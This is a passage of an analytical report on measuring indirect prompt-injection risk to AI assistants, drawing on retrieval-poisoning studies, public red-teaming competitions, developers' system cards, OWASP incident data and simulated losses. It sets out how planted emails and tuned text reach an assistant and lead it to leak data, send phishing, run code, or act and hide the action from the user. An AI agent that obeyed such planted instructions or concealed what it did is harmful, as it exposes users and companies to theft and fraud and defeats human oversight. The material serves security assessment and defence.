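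The researchers then replaced the copied question with a short string of words and word fragments, tuned by repeatedly querying the embedding model. On seven collections, five to ten tokens were enough for nearly perfect retrieval. The size of the collection had no observable effect, but the attack was more likely to fail when genuine passages closely matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A company with several good documents on a subject is therefore somewhat harder to attack on that subject.

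For a more realistic test, Chang and colleagues used one employee's mailbox from the Enron archive, a large public collection of real business emails. They had an AI model generate ten questions from the employee's history and planted one malicious email for each question. The table shows how often an assistant based on GPT-4o retrieved the planted email, and how often the whole attack succeeded.

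| Attacker's goal | Copied question: retrieved / succeeded | Tuned text: retrieved / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate the answer | 100% / 14% | 100% / 2% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 56% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Send phishing emails to all contacts | 100% / 99% | 100% / 92% |
| Run malicious code | 100% / 2% | 100% / 4% |
| Run malicious code, with several agents | 100% / 56% | 100% / 72% |

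Retrieval was nearly certain in most of these tests, but success ranged from 2 to 99 per cent depending on what the model would do after reading the email. Retrieval was less reliable in the phishing-link test because the assistant often rewrote the employee's question before searching, which made the copied question a poorer match. Among the emails it retrieved, the attack succeeded about 68 per cent of the time (38 ÷ 56), almost the same as the 66 per cent for the tuned text, so the two versions differed almost entirely in how often they were retrieved.

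These figures are still at the high end, because the attacker knew each question and could query the assistant's embedding model. Tuned text often fails on a different model. For example, text tuned on one small open model was retrieved only 10 per cent of the time with OpenAI's model. Where the attacker can query the right model, tuning costs as little as $0.21 per question, which would deter few people.

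### What re-ranking changes

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested re-ranking, which Chang and colleagues did not. A re-ranker is a slower, more thorough model that reorders the search results and drops the weakest. In the tests, which used Amazon product data, a seller alters a product listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. The search passes ten listings to the re-ranker, which keeps five, and the assistant's model recommends three of those. Before it was altered, each listing had been ranked last of the ten by the re-ranker.

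With embedding search, averaged over seven published attacks, 83 per cent of the altered listings were still among the ten retrieved, 31 per cent reached the assistant's model and 24 per cent were recommended. So the re-ranker passed on 38 per cent of the altered listings it received, and the model recommended 77 per cent of those. With keyword search, the three averages were 77, 27 and 21 per cent.

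The averages cover seven attacks with very different success rates, three of which almost never worked. A fixed instruction to override the task succeeded 46 per cent of the time when the test skipped the search, but only 17.5 per cent when the test included it, because the added text made the listing less relevant to the query. The success rate of another attack, which used persuasive text that repeated the customer's query, rose from 54.5 to 59 per cent when the test included the search. An assessor who expects a competent attacker should use the 59 per cent rate rather than the 24 per cent average.

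The re-ranker isn't necessarily a defence, either. Here it was a language model, so the planted text could influence it too. When it reordered the ten listings without dropping any, the average success rate rose by 16.5 percentage points.

A company can measure the retrieval factor for its own system by adding harmless, marked passages to a copy of the collection, replaying a month of logged questions with permissions, filters and re-ranking switched on, and counting how often a marked passage reaches the model. The person who writes the passages shouldn't see the log first, since an outside attacker wouldn't have it.

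## How often models obey injected instructions

The next factor is the probability that the model follows the instructions in a malicious email once that email is in its input. In January 2025, a Google DeepMind team described how it measures this for Gemini, using the email-summary test mentioned earlier. The agent receives a made-up conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if the malicious email gets the agent to send that information to the attacker, and fails if the agent only writes the summary.

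Google produces the emails with three automated methods. In Actor Critic, an attacking model suggests a wording, receives an estimate of the probability that it will work, and revises it until an attack succeeds. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the information and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning searches for wordings in ordinary language, guided only by the agent's written replies. The attacker doesn't know what the user has said, so Google tries the finished emails on a varied set of conversations. An email scores well only if it can extract whatever private information a conversation contains.

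Google makes the attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Strong attacks suit its purpose of tracking whether Gemini's defences improve. But the resulting rate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed over a given period, and it describes emails that a company may rarely or never receive. Two of the three methods need probability scores that a stranger attacking a commercial assistant usually can't see. The rate also excludes the effort behind the attack. If an attacker discards 10,000 drafts before finding an email that works in half of all conversations, the success rate is 50 per cent, not one in 20,000.

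Google's account explains the method but gives no success rates. An assessor has to get those from public competitions and developers' reports on their own models, which count attempts in other ways.

### 272,000 attempts at 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. The 464 participants attacked agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard.

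Each participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Averaged over models, it was 4.8 per cent for agents with tools, 3.1 per cent for agents operating a screen and 2.5 per cent for coding agents.

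The 3.2 per cent success rate counts every attack that participants tried, including rough drafts. Participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. This higher rate leaves out most of the drafts that had visibly failed.

The success rate also depends on whether an attack counts only if the model conceals it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about 53 per cent of those cases, so its success rate was 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action in 24 per cent of the cases where it took it, so its success rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, the company suffers a loss even if the employee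 notices. For that kind of harm, the assessor should use the rate of harmful actions, which for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 2 per cent.

### Why the competition rate can be too low

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, not as real-world attack frequencies. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess most of this.

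However, the average also includes beginners' attempts and first drafts. To see how good attacks perform, the researchers selected 2,679 successful ones and ran them again on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2.5 per cent of cases, up from 0.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45 per cent, up from 8.5. At least half of the attacks that had originally succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded again when rerun on the same model.

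This matters because an attacker can pay for access to a commercial model, try hundreds of drafts in private and send a company only the one that worked. The chance that the company's assistant obeys that single email could be closer to 50 per cent than to 0.5 per cent. The assistant's tools and system prompt will differ from those in the attacker's tests, which should lower the chance, but some attacks transfer well. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

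A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results. Four participants each wrote all the attacks in one of the four most widely applicable templates. The published 95 per cent interval for agents with tools, 4.68 to 4.96 per cent, accounts for the number of attempts but not for differences in skill between participants, so it is too narrow as a guide to what another 464 people would achieve.

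### What developers report

AI developers publish test results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

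OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses a Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier that year. The attacks cover tools, coding and screen use, and try to make the agent do things like steal or delete data, or make unauthorised payments. OpenAI ran Astra with safeguards on. The table shows the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios.

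| Model | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns with different results, presumably because the two developers used different attacks or settings. The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 8.5 per cent for Astra are therefore not directly comparable. Comparisons within a column are safer. Astra did much better than Sol on the same attacks, although Astra's safeguards may account for part of the difference.

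Success rates were lower in OpenAI's own test, where 0.21 per cent of indirect injections succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77 per cent against the earlier model. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that attacker's methods. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

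The ranking of models can change from one test to another. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, of which Sol is the most capable. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Sol had the highest attack success rate, at 3.77 per cent, compared with 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier quotes, Sol was the most robust of the three. A company that uses a cheaper model to read thousands of documents therefore needs an attack success rate for that model, because it can't assume that the model is either safer or riskier than the flagship. Cheaper models are also improving. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the launch of Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

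### What safeguards change

VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports how often prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 when it operated a web browser. With extended reasoning switched on, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5 per cent succeeded with them, so the safeguards let through about 1.6 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded (0.5 ÷ 31.5).

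This ratio is close to what the last factor in the chain requires, because it covers only injections that the model would have obeyed. An assessor who starts from the 0.5 per cent should leave these safeguards out of that factor, since counting them twice would make the risk look about 60 times smaller than it was in the test.

A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get these safeguards. In that case, 31.5 per cent is a more relevant starting point than the developer's lower figure.

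### One attempt or a hundred

Attackers can usually try more than once, and the effect of repetition depends on why attacks fail. Suppose a test finds a 1 per cent success rate per attempt. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 - (1 - 0.01)^100 = 63 per cent

But the same 1 per cent could also arise if the model always obeys in 1 per cent of scenarios and never obeys in the rest. After 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker would still have succeeded in only 1 per cent of them. A single-attempt rate can't distinguish between these cases, so an assessor also needs to know what happened when the testers repeated the attacks.

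According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been higher, at 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100.

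A simple mixture fits these numbers well. Assume that 37 per cent of scenarios are immune and that each attempt in the others has an independent 7.5 per cent chance of success. The predicted rates are then 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent:

| Attempts | Reported | All scenarios alike | 37% of scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

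The fit doesn't prove that any scenario is immune, because three observations can't rule out that the hardest scenarios have a tiny chance of failure per attempt and would start to fail after a thousand attempts. Success was similarly uneven across scenarios in the competition. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, attackers would be expected to succeed at least once in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in 13, though participants didn't spread their attempts evenly.

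An early government test found the same pattern at much higher rates. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, part of NIST), reports attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. Across five such tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

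Safeguards can also look much weaker after many attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a screen with extended reasoning and no safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A safeguard that stops nearly every attempt may still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, for example, 100 independent attempts have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

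Whether a real attacker gets 100 attempts depends on the system. Sending 100 emails to one employee is easy but may trigger a spam filter or make someone suspicious. The attacker also learns less than a competitor does, because a failed email normally produces no reply to study. A document planted in a shared folder, however, gives the attacker another attempt each time the assistant retrieves it.

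### When every attack fails

In some tests, no injections now succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. How much of an improvement this is depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were on, since the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5 per cent without them and 0.5 per cent with them. Opus 4.8 had also scored zero on 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. Google, however, writing about its own office software, says that indirect injection isn't a technical problem one can solve and leave behind.

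A zero still leaves room for a positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 - p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The bound is about 1.5 per cent after 200 failed attacks and 2.3 per cent after 129. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a success. The bound is the highest rate that the data leave reasonably plausible, whereas Laplace's rule would give a single best guess of about 0.5 per cent after 200 failures.

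If a company receives 60 malicious emails a year, each with a 50 per cent chance of being retrieved and a 10 per cent chance that no control intervenes, an obedience rate at the 1.5 per cent bound gives 0.045 harmful events a year, or one every 22 years. That may be acceptable for an assistant that summarises newsletters, but the company might want more than 200 tests before ruling out the risk for one that can pay invoices.

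The n in the formula must count independent tests. Suppose the 200 attacks were 20 attempts in each of 10 scenarios, and each scenario is either vulnerable or immune. Then n is 10, not 200, and the upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 26 per cent. VentureBeat also reports a 0 per cent success rate for Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment "across 200 attempts". If 200 was the number of attempts allowed in each scenario, as it seems to have been in the screen test, the bound depends on how many scenarios there were.

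The number of scenarios can also limit the precision of other results. The screen test's rates of 78.6 and 57.1 per cent match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test did have only 14 scenarios, the 57.1 per cent result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29 to 82 per cent, despite the large number of attempts.

The bound also doesn't cover kinds of attack that weren't in the test. If two hundred attacks in English all fail, that doesn't limit the success rate of attacks in Welsh. A more serious problem is that a real attacker looks for an attack that works, rather than drawing one at random from the tester's collection.

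### Attackers who study the defence

In CAISI's test, the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and its UK counterpart then developed new attacks for that model using one set of tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, although the testers had developed them in an office environment.

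*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, which emphasise the user's instructions in the prompt, let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

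Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their 90 per cent is therefore closer to the chance that a determined attacker eventually finds an attack that works than to the chance that a given email works. They also chose the attack they expected to do best against each defence, and tested the defences one at a time, whereas a company may combine several.

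Attackers' ability to adapt is also the main reason to be cautious about the rates in the system cards. The 1,810 attacks that OpenAI used came from competitions before Astra's release, so the attackers couldn't have tailored them to its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues plan regular new competitions because fixed collections of attacks go out of date. For the same reason, a model's rate could rise after launch even if the developer changes nothing.

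### Choosing a rate for an estimate

An assessor should first choose the rate at which agents obey instructions to cause the harm in question. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom for them. The agent often ran a malicious script but carried out the large theft much less often, so the average of 57 per cent is a poor estimate for either task.

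Mixing tasks can also distort the expected loss. Suppose an agent receives equal numbers of instructions that would cost $100 and $100,000, and obeys 90 per cent of the former and 10 per cent of the latter. Multiplying the average success rate (50 per cent) by the average stake ($50,050) gives an expected loss of about $25,000 per attack. Calculating the loss separately for each type gives $90 and $10,000, for an average of $5,045. The first method's estimate is about five times too high because it ignores that the agent obeys the expensive instructions less often. If the agent obeyed them more often, the first method would underestimate the loss.

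The assessor also has to decide how good the attackers are. Return to the company that receives 60 malicious emails a year, and suppose that 58 contain text copied from the internet, which its model obeys 0.2 per cent of the time. The other two come from people who rehearsed against the same model, and work half the time. The expected number of obeyed emails, if the search retrieved all of them, would be

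58 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.12

If the chances of retrieval and of no control intervening stay the same, this gives about 0.056 harmful events a year. Using 0.2 per cent for all 60 would give 0.006. The two rehearsed emails account for 90 per cent of the 0.056, so halving the rate at which the model obeys copied text would barely change the estimate, but one more rehearsed email a year would raise it by almost half.

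## What incident records show

Records of past incidents might show how many emails tested beforehand by attackers a company will receive in a year, and how often such emails have already done harm elsewhere. Security tests can't show either. OWASP (2026) used thousands of these records for the 2026 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in 2025, but it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone.

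### How OWASP combined votes and records

Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied entirely on practitioners' votes about which risks matter most. For this edition, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built programs called classifiers to sort them into categories. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14 per cent, did not affect the ranking.

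The votes counted for 75 per cent of the result and the incident data for 25 per cent. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The data could still move a risk up or down where it differed sharply from the votes.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes and incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
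| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 | Both supported the rise |
| Unbounded consumption (no effective limit on computing costs) | 10 | 6 | Votes drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

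OWASP presumably averaged scores of some kind, because averaging ranks can't have put prompt injection first. Its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Information disclosure would average 2 if it came second in both lists, and would take first place. As an invented example, suppose prompt injection scored 1.0 in the vote and 0.05 on incidents, and disclosure scored 0.7 on both. Prompt injection would lead by 0.76 to 0.70. If the incident data counted for a third instead of a quarter, it would trail by 0.68 to 0.70. First place can therefore depend on the weight, which OWASP chose by judgement.

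### "Few" could mean 600

If OWASP ranked risks by number of records and gave each record one category, at least ten other categories had as many records as prompt injection or more. Prompt injection could then account for at most 603 of the 6,639 records, or one in eleven, and the real number may be far lower. But there are 1,075 unsorted records, more than that maximum, so the ranking by incidents could change if many of them were caused by prompt injections that nobody identified.

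A vulnerability database lists flaws, so the number of entries can be higher or lower than the number of harmful events. Some entries describe flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak, while a flaw that criminals used against 10,000 companies may have a single entry.

Not every injection on record involves retrieved documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection to include any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user. A company that wants to know about malicious emails would have to separate the indirect injections from the direct ones.

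### Is the low count good news?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": security teams work hard to block prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, because safeguards made a large difference in the browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8.

If OWASP is right, the count would understate the risk to a company that lacks good defences or stops maintaining them. If a company's controls keep the number of harmful events low, its remaining risk is low too, so the count doesn't necessarily understate it.

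Other comments from the project fit less easily with this explanation. Steve Wilson, who founded the project and works for a security company, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That should lead to more successful attacks, unless controls outside the model are stopping them. Low incident counts could mean that hardly anyone attacked or that victims never noticed, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by an application security company, says they mean the defences are working.

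Attacks of this kind are likely under-reported because the user may see nothing wrong, especially when the agent conceals what it has done. A company that notices an attack may keep it private, or may never find out which document caused it.

Another problem is that some categories describe causes and others describe consequences. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes an OWASP diagram with three rings. Prompt injection is in the outer ring, with the other ways into a system. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, among the weaknesses that make an attack worse. The centre holds the final harms: leaked data, excessive consumption and misinformation. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) adds that a risk can belong to more than one ring.

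Suppose a malicious email makes an assistant forward a customer list. The victim may report only the leak, and a classifier that reads the report will probably choose "sensitive information disclosure", which is correct but omits the cause. Misinformation and disclosure, which both ranked high on incidents regardless of the votes, are in the centre of the diagram, which fits this explanation. However, excessive agency also ranked high, and it isn't a final harm. Many disclosures also don't involve injection. Infosecurity Magazine gives the typical case as a user who accidentally enters confidential data, which the model later reveals to someone else.

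Finally, harmful injections may be rare. Criminals can already use phishing and stolen passwords, which don't depend on an assistant retrieving a particular text. Dangerous instructions are scarce on the open web, which is consistent with this, although a targeted attack is more likely to arrive by email or in a shared file.

### Ten records, four situations

All four explanations can produce the same public count. The next table shows how, using invented figures for 1,000 companies over one year.

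| Main reason for the low count | Attempts | Harmful events | Events made public | Made public as injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 50,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Under-reporting | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Labels based on consequences | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Few attempts | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average company has 0.01 harmful events a year in the first and last rows and one a year in the other two. A public database gives only the figure in the last column, so it can't show which row is most accurate.

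The other columns require data from inside companies. Auditors could take a random sample of companies and search their logs for injected instructions, actions that followed them and controls that stopped those actions. The sample has to be random because companies that volunteer probably have better security than average. Many blocked attempts and few harmful events would support OWASP's explanation. Many unreported harmful events would suggest under-reporting, and few attempts would suggest that attacks are rare. Companies could also help measure attempts by connecting an assistant to decoy mailboxes, with no real data involved.

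To test the effect of labels, reviewers could reread a sample of the 6,639 records and give each one both a cause and a consequence. They would need an "unknown" option for the cause, because a report that mentions only leaked data is no evidence for or against injection. If many of the recorded disclosures turned out to have started with an injection, relabeling alone would change the ranking by incidents.

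Two separate lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose an insurer knows of 40 harmful injections, a regulator knows of 30, and 6 are on both lists. The regulator's list contains 6 of the insurer's 40, or 15 per cent. If it contains the same share of all harmful injections, then

total = 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200

The two lists together contain 64 distinct incidents, so 136 would be on neither. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, which would make the total higher than 200. Neither list provides much information about attacks that no victim notices.

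### Why misinformation went the other way

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the ranking. OWASP attributes this to software now acting on what models write, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which an engineer spends three hours looking for a nonexistent software flaw that an assistant reported.

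Misinformation is also more likely than prompt injection to produce incident records. It needs no attacker, so any deployment can produce it, and people can often check the false statement. An injection that steals data may leave no visible trace. Some misinformation may start with an injection, such as an email that makes an assistant misreport the amount due on an invoice. If records show more misinformation than injection, the difference could therefore partly reflect which failures people can see.

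Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data show what has caused harm. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to gaps in the databases, but treats the high count for misinformation as evidence that practitioners underestimate the problem. Both conclusions may be correct, but each needs evidence beyond the count.

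The vote could also be consistent with the incident data, because practitioners voted on which risks matter most, not which happen most often. A thousand incidents of misinformation that cost $50 each would add up to $50,000, while a single mailbox stolen through prompt injection could cost $500,000.

### What a confirmed case has to prove

Published accounts of prompt injection mix harmful events with demonstrations, such as EchoLeak, and attempts with no confirmed success, such as the scam advert that Unit 42 found. Neither example can count towards the frequency of harmful events, but both are good reasons to test a system.

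OWASP's document includes a scenario close to the office example. Someone plants text in an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket, and a user's assistant reads it and acts with that user's higher permissions. The assistant might then copy private code or the contents of a database, which the attacker could not have reached directly. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an article by a Japanese IT company, quotes the scenario along with a reference to 2025 work by Invariant Labs. The scenario explains how the harm could happen, but it can't be counted as an incident without a named or at least verifiable victim.

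To confirm that a prompt injection caused an incident, investigators would need the planted text and a log showing that it was in the assistant's input before the assistant acted. They would also have to rule out other causes. If an assistant leaked a file after reading a malicious email, for example, the user might have asked it to share the file, the model might have made an unrelated mistake, or an intruder might have used a stolen password.

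Rerunning the task can help show whether an email caused an assistant to send a file. If the assistant sends the file in 18 of 20 runs with the email in its input and in none of 20 runs without it, the email is very probably the cause. One run of each would be much weaker evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The test also has to use the model version and permissions from the day of the incident, which the company may no longer have.

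Investigators need evidence of the loss as well as the cause. They can document a fraudulent payment, the hours that staff spent on the response or the cost of notifying customers. They should leave out the value of everything the assistant could have reached but didn't, because that is what a worse event might have cost. An incident with a proven cause and an unknown loss can still count towards event frequency, but it adds little to an estimate of the mean loss per event.

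### From a count to a rate

Suppose a database lists 100 harmful injections one year and 200 the next, while the number of deployed assistants grows from 10,000 to 40,000. The yearly rate falls from 1 incident per 100 assistants to 0.5. If reporting hasn't changed, the average assistant has become safer, even though the number of incidents has doubled.

Dividing harmful events by attempts gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, which a company still has to multiply by its own number of attempts to estimate how often harmful events will occur. Dividing them by company-years (one company operating an assistant for one year) gives that frequency directly, without separate estimates of retrieval, obedience and controls. The frequency is only useful for similar companies, so an assistant that summarises newsletters and one that can pay invoices need separate rates.

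Existing databases are better at collecting cases than at measuring exposure. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public index with more than 7,000 entries, which readers can sort by year, severity, product and OWASP category. The software behind it, *genai incidents*, merges OECD incident records with entries from databases of software flaws. An analyst could use the index to find cases to investigate more closely. To calculate a rate, the analyst would have to remove the flaws that caused no known harm, then find out how many systems were in use.

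The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will produce more reports. Since 11 September 2026, it has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to submit a fuller notification. Constantin (2026) explains in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that the act applies to products, not to how a company deploys an agent. A company that gives a sound product far too many permissions might therefore suffer a harmful injection even though the manufacturer has no flaw to report. One report can also cover any number of victims.

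Such reports would be more useful if they stated how many customers had the affected feature switched on, how many the attack reached and how many suffered harm. Manufacturers that run the assistant on their own servers could supply at least the first figure from their own records. An insurer could collect similar data by asking every policyholder each year whether it uses an assistant, what the assistant can do and whether it has caused a loss. Answers of "no loss" matter as much as the others, because calculating the loss rate requires the total number of policyholders that use an assistant.

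The result would still need a correction for incidents that nobody notices or reports:

event frequency = reported events ÷ (company-years × share noticed × share of noticed events reported)

Suppose 2,000 comparable companies report a total of six harmful injections in a year, or 0.003 per company. If companies notice half of these events and report one in five of those they notice, the estimate rises to 6 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.03 per company a year, or one every 33 years. With only six reports, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, even if both fractions are exactly right. If companies noticed only a tenth of the events, the estimate would be 0.15.

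## Simulated losses for a retrieval service

A company with no incident data can attack its own system, assume a range of losses for each kind of successful attack and simulate the results. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) did this in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* for a small retrieval service that held made-up personal data. Five attacks, each of a different kind, had a combined expected loss of $313,712. Cutting off access to the data lowered this to $18,966, redacting the data lowered it to $134,425, and filtering the model's answers made almost no difference. These figures are losses from one set of attacks, not annual losses.

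### Five attacks and three controls

The service ran a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It searched 100,000 lines of synthetic names and US social security numbers. When no line was similar enough to the question, the model answered without any retrieved text.

Moulton and colleagues attacked the service with garak, an open-source tool that sends a model many hostile prompts and checks the replies automatically. They wrote the personal-data test themselves and used garak's standard settings for the rest. They also assumed a range of losses for a successful attack of each kind:

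| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Lowest loss | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Get names and numbers out of the collection | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Latent injection | Hide an instruction in text the model is working on | $1,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Prompt injection | Override the model's instructions directly | $1,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Attack generation | Provoke failures with prompts that a second model writes | $500 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
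| Divergence | Make the model repeat a given string | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

They then repeated the attacks with one control at a time. Access control limited which documents the search could return, based on attributes such as the user's role. Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to replace names and other personal details in the retrieved text before it reached the model. The output filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked each finished answer against a list of rules and replaced any answer that broke one.

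### Laplace's rule

All 50 attempts to extract personal data from the unprotected service succeeded, but that doesn't make the next success certain. Moulton and colleagues estimated the probability with Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts,

probability of success = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. It follows from assuming that, before the test, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible. Fifty successes in 50 attempts give an estimated success rate of 51 ÷ 52, or 98.1 per cent, and no successes in 50 give 1.9 per cent.

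The rule never gives a probability of zero, but when every attack fails, its estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts. With access control, all 50 personal-data attacks failed, so the remaining expected loss of $3,157 comes entirely from the imaginary success that the rule adds. If the researchers had made 500 attempts and all had failed, the expected loss would have been about $370, although the service would have been no safer.

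The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. According to garak's *FAQ*, the tool collects several replies to each prompt, so 500 attempts contain fewer than 500 distinct attacks.

### Ten thousand simulated attacks

Moulton and colleagues used triangle distributions to estimate the cost of a successful attack. Such a distribution requires only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Its probability density rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest.

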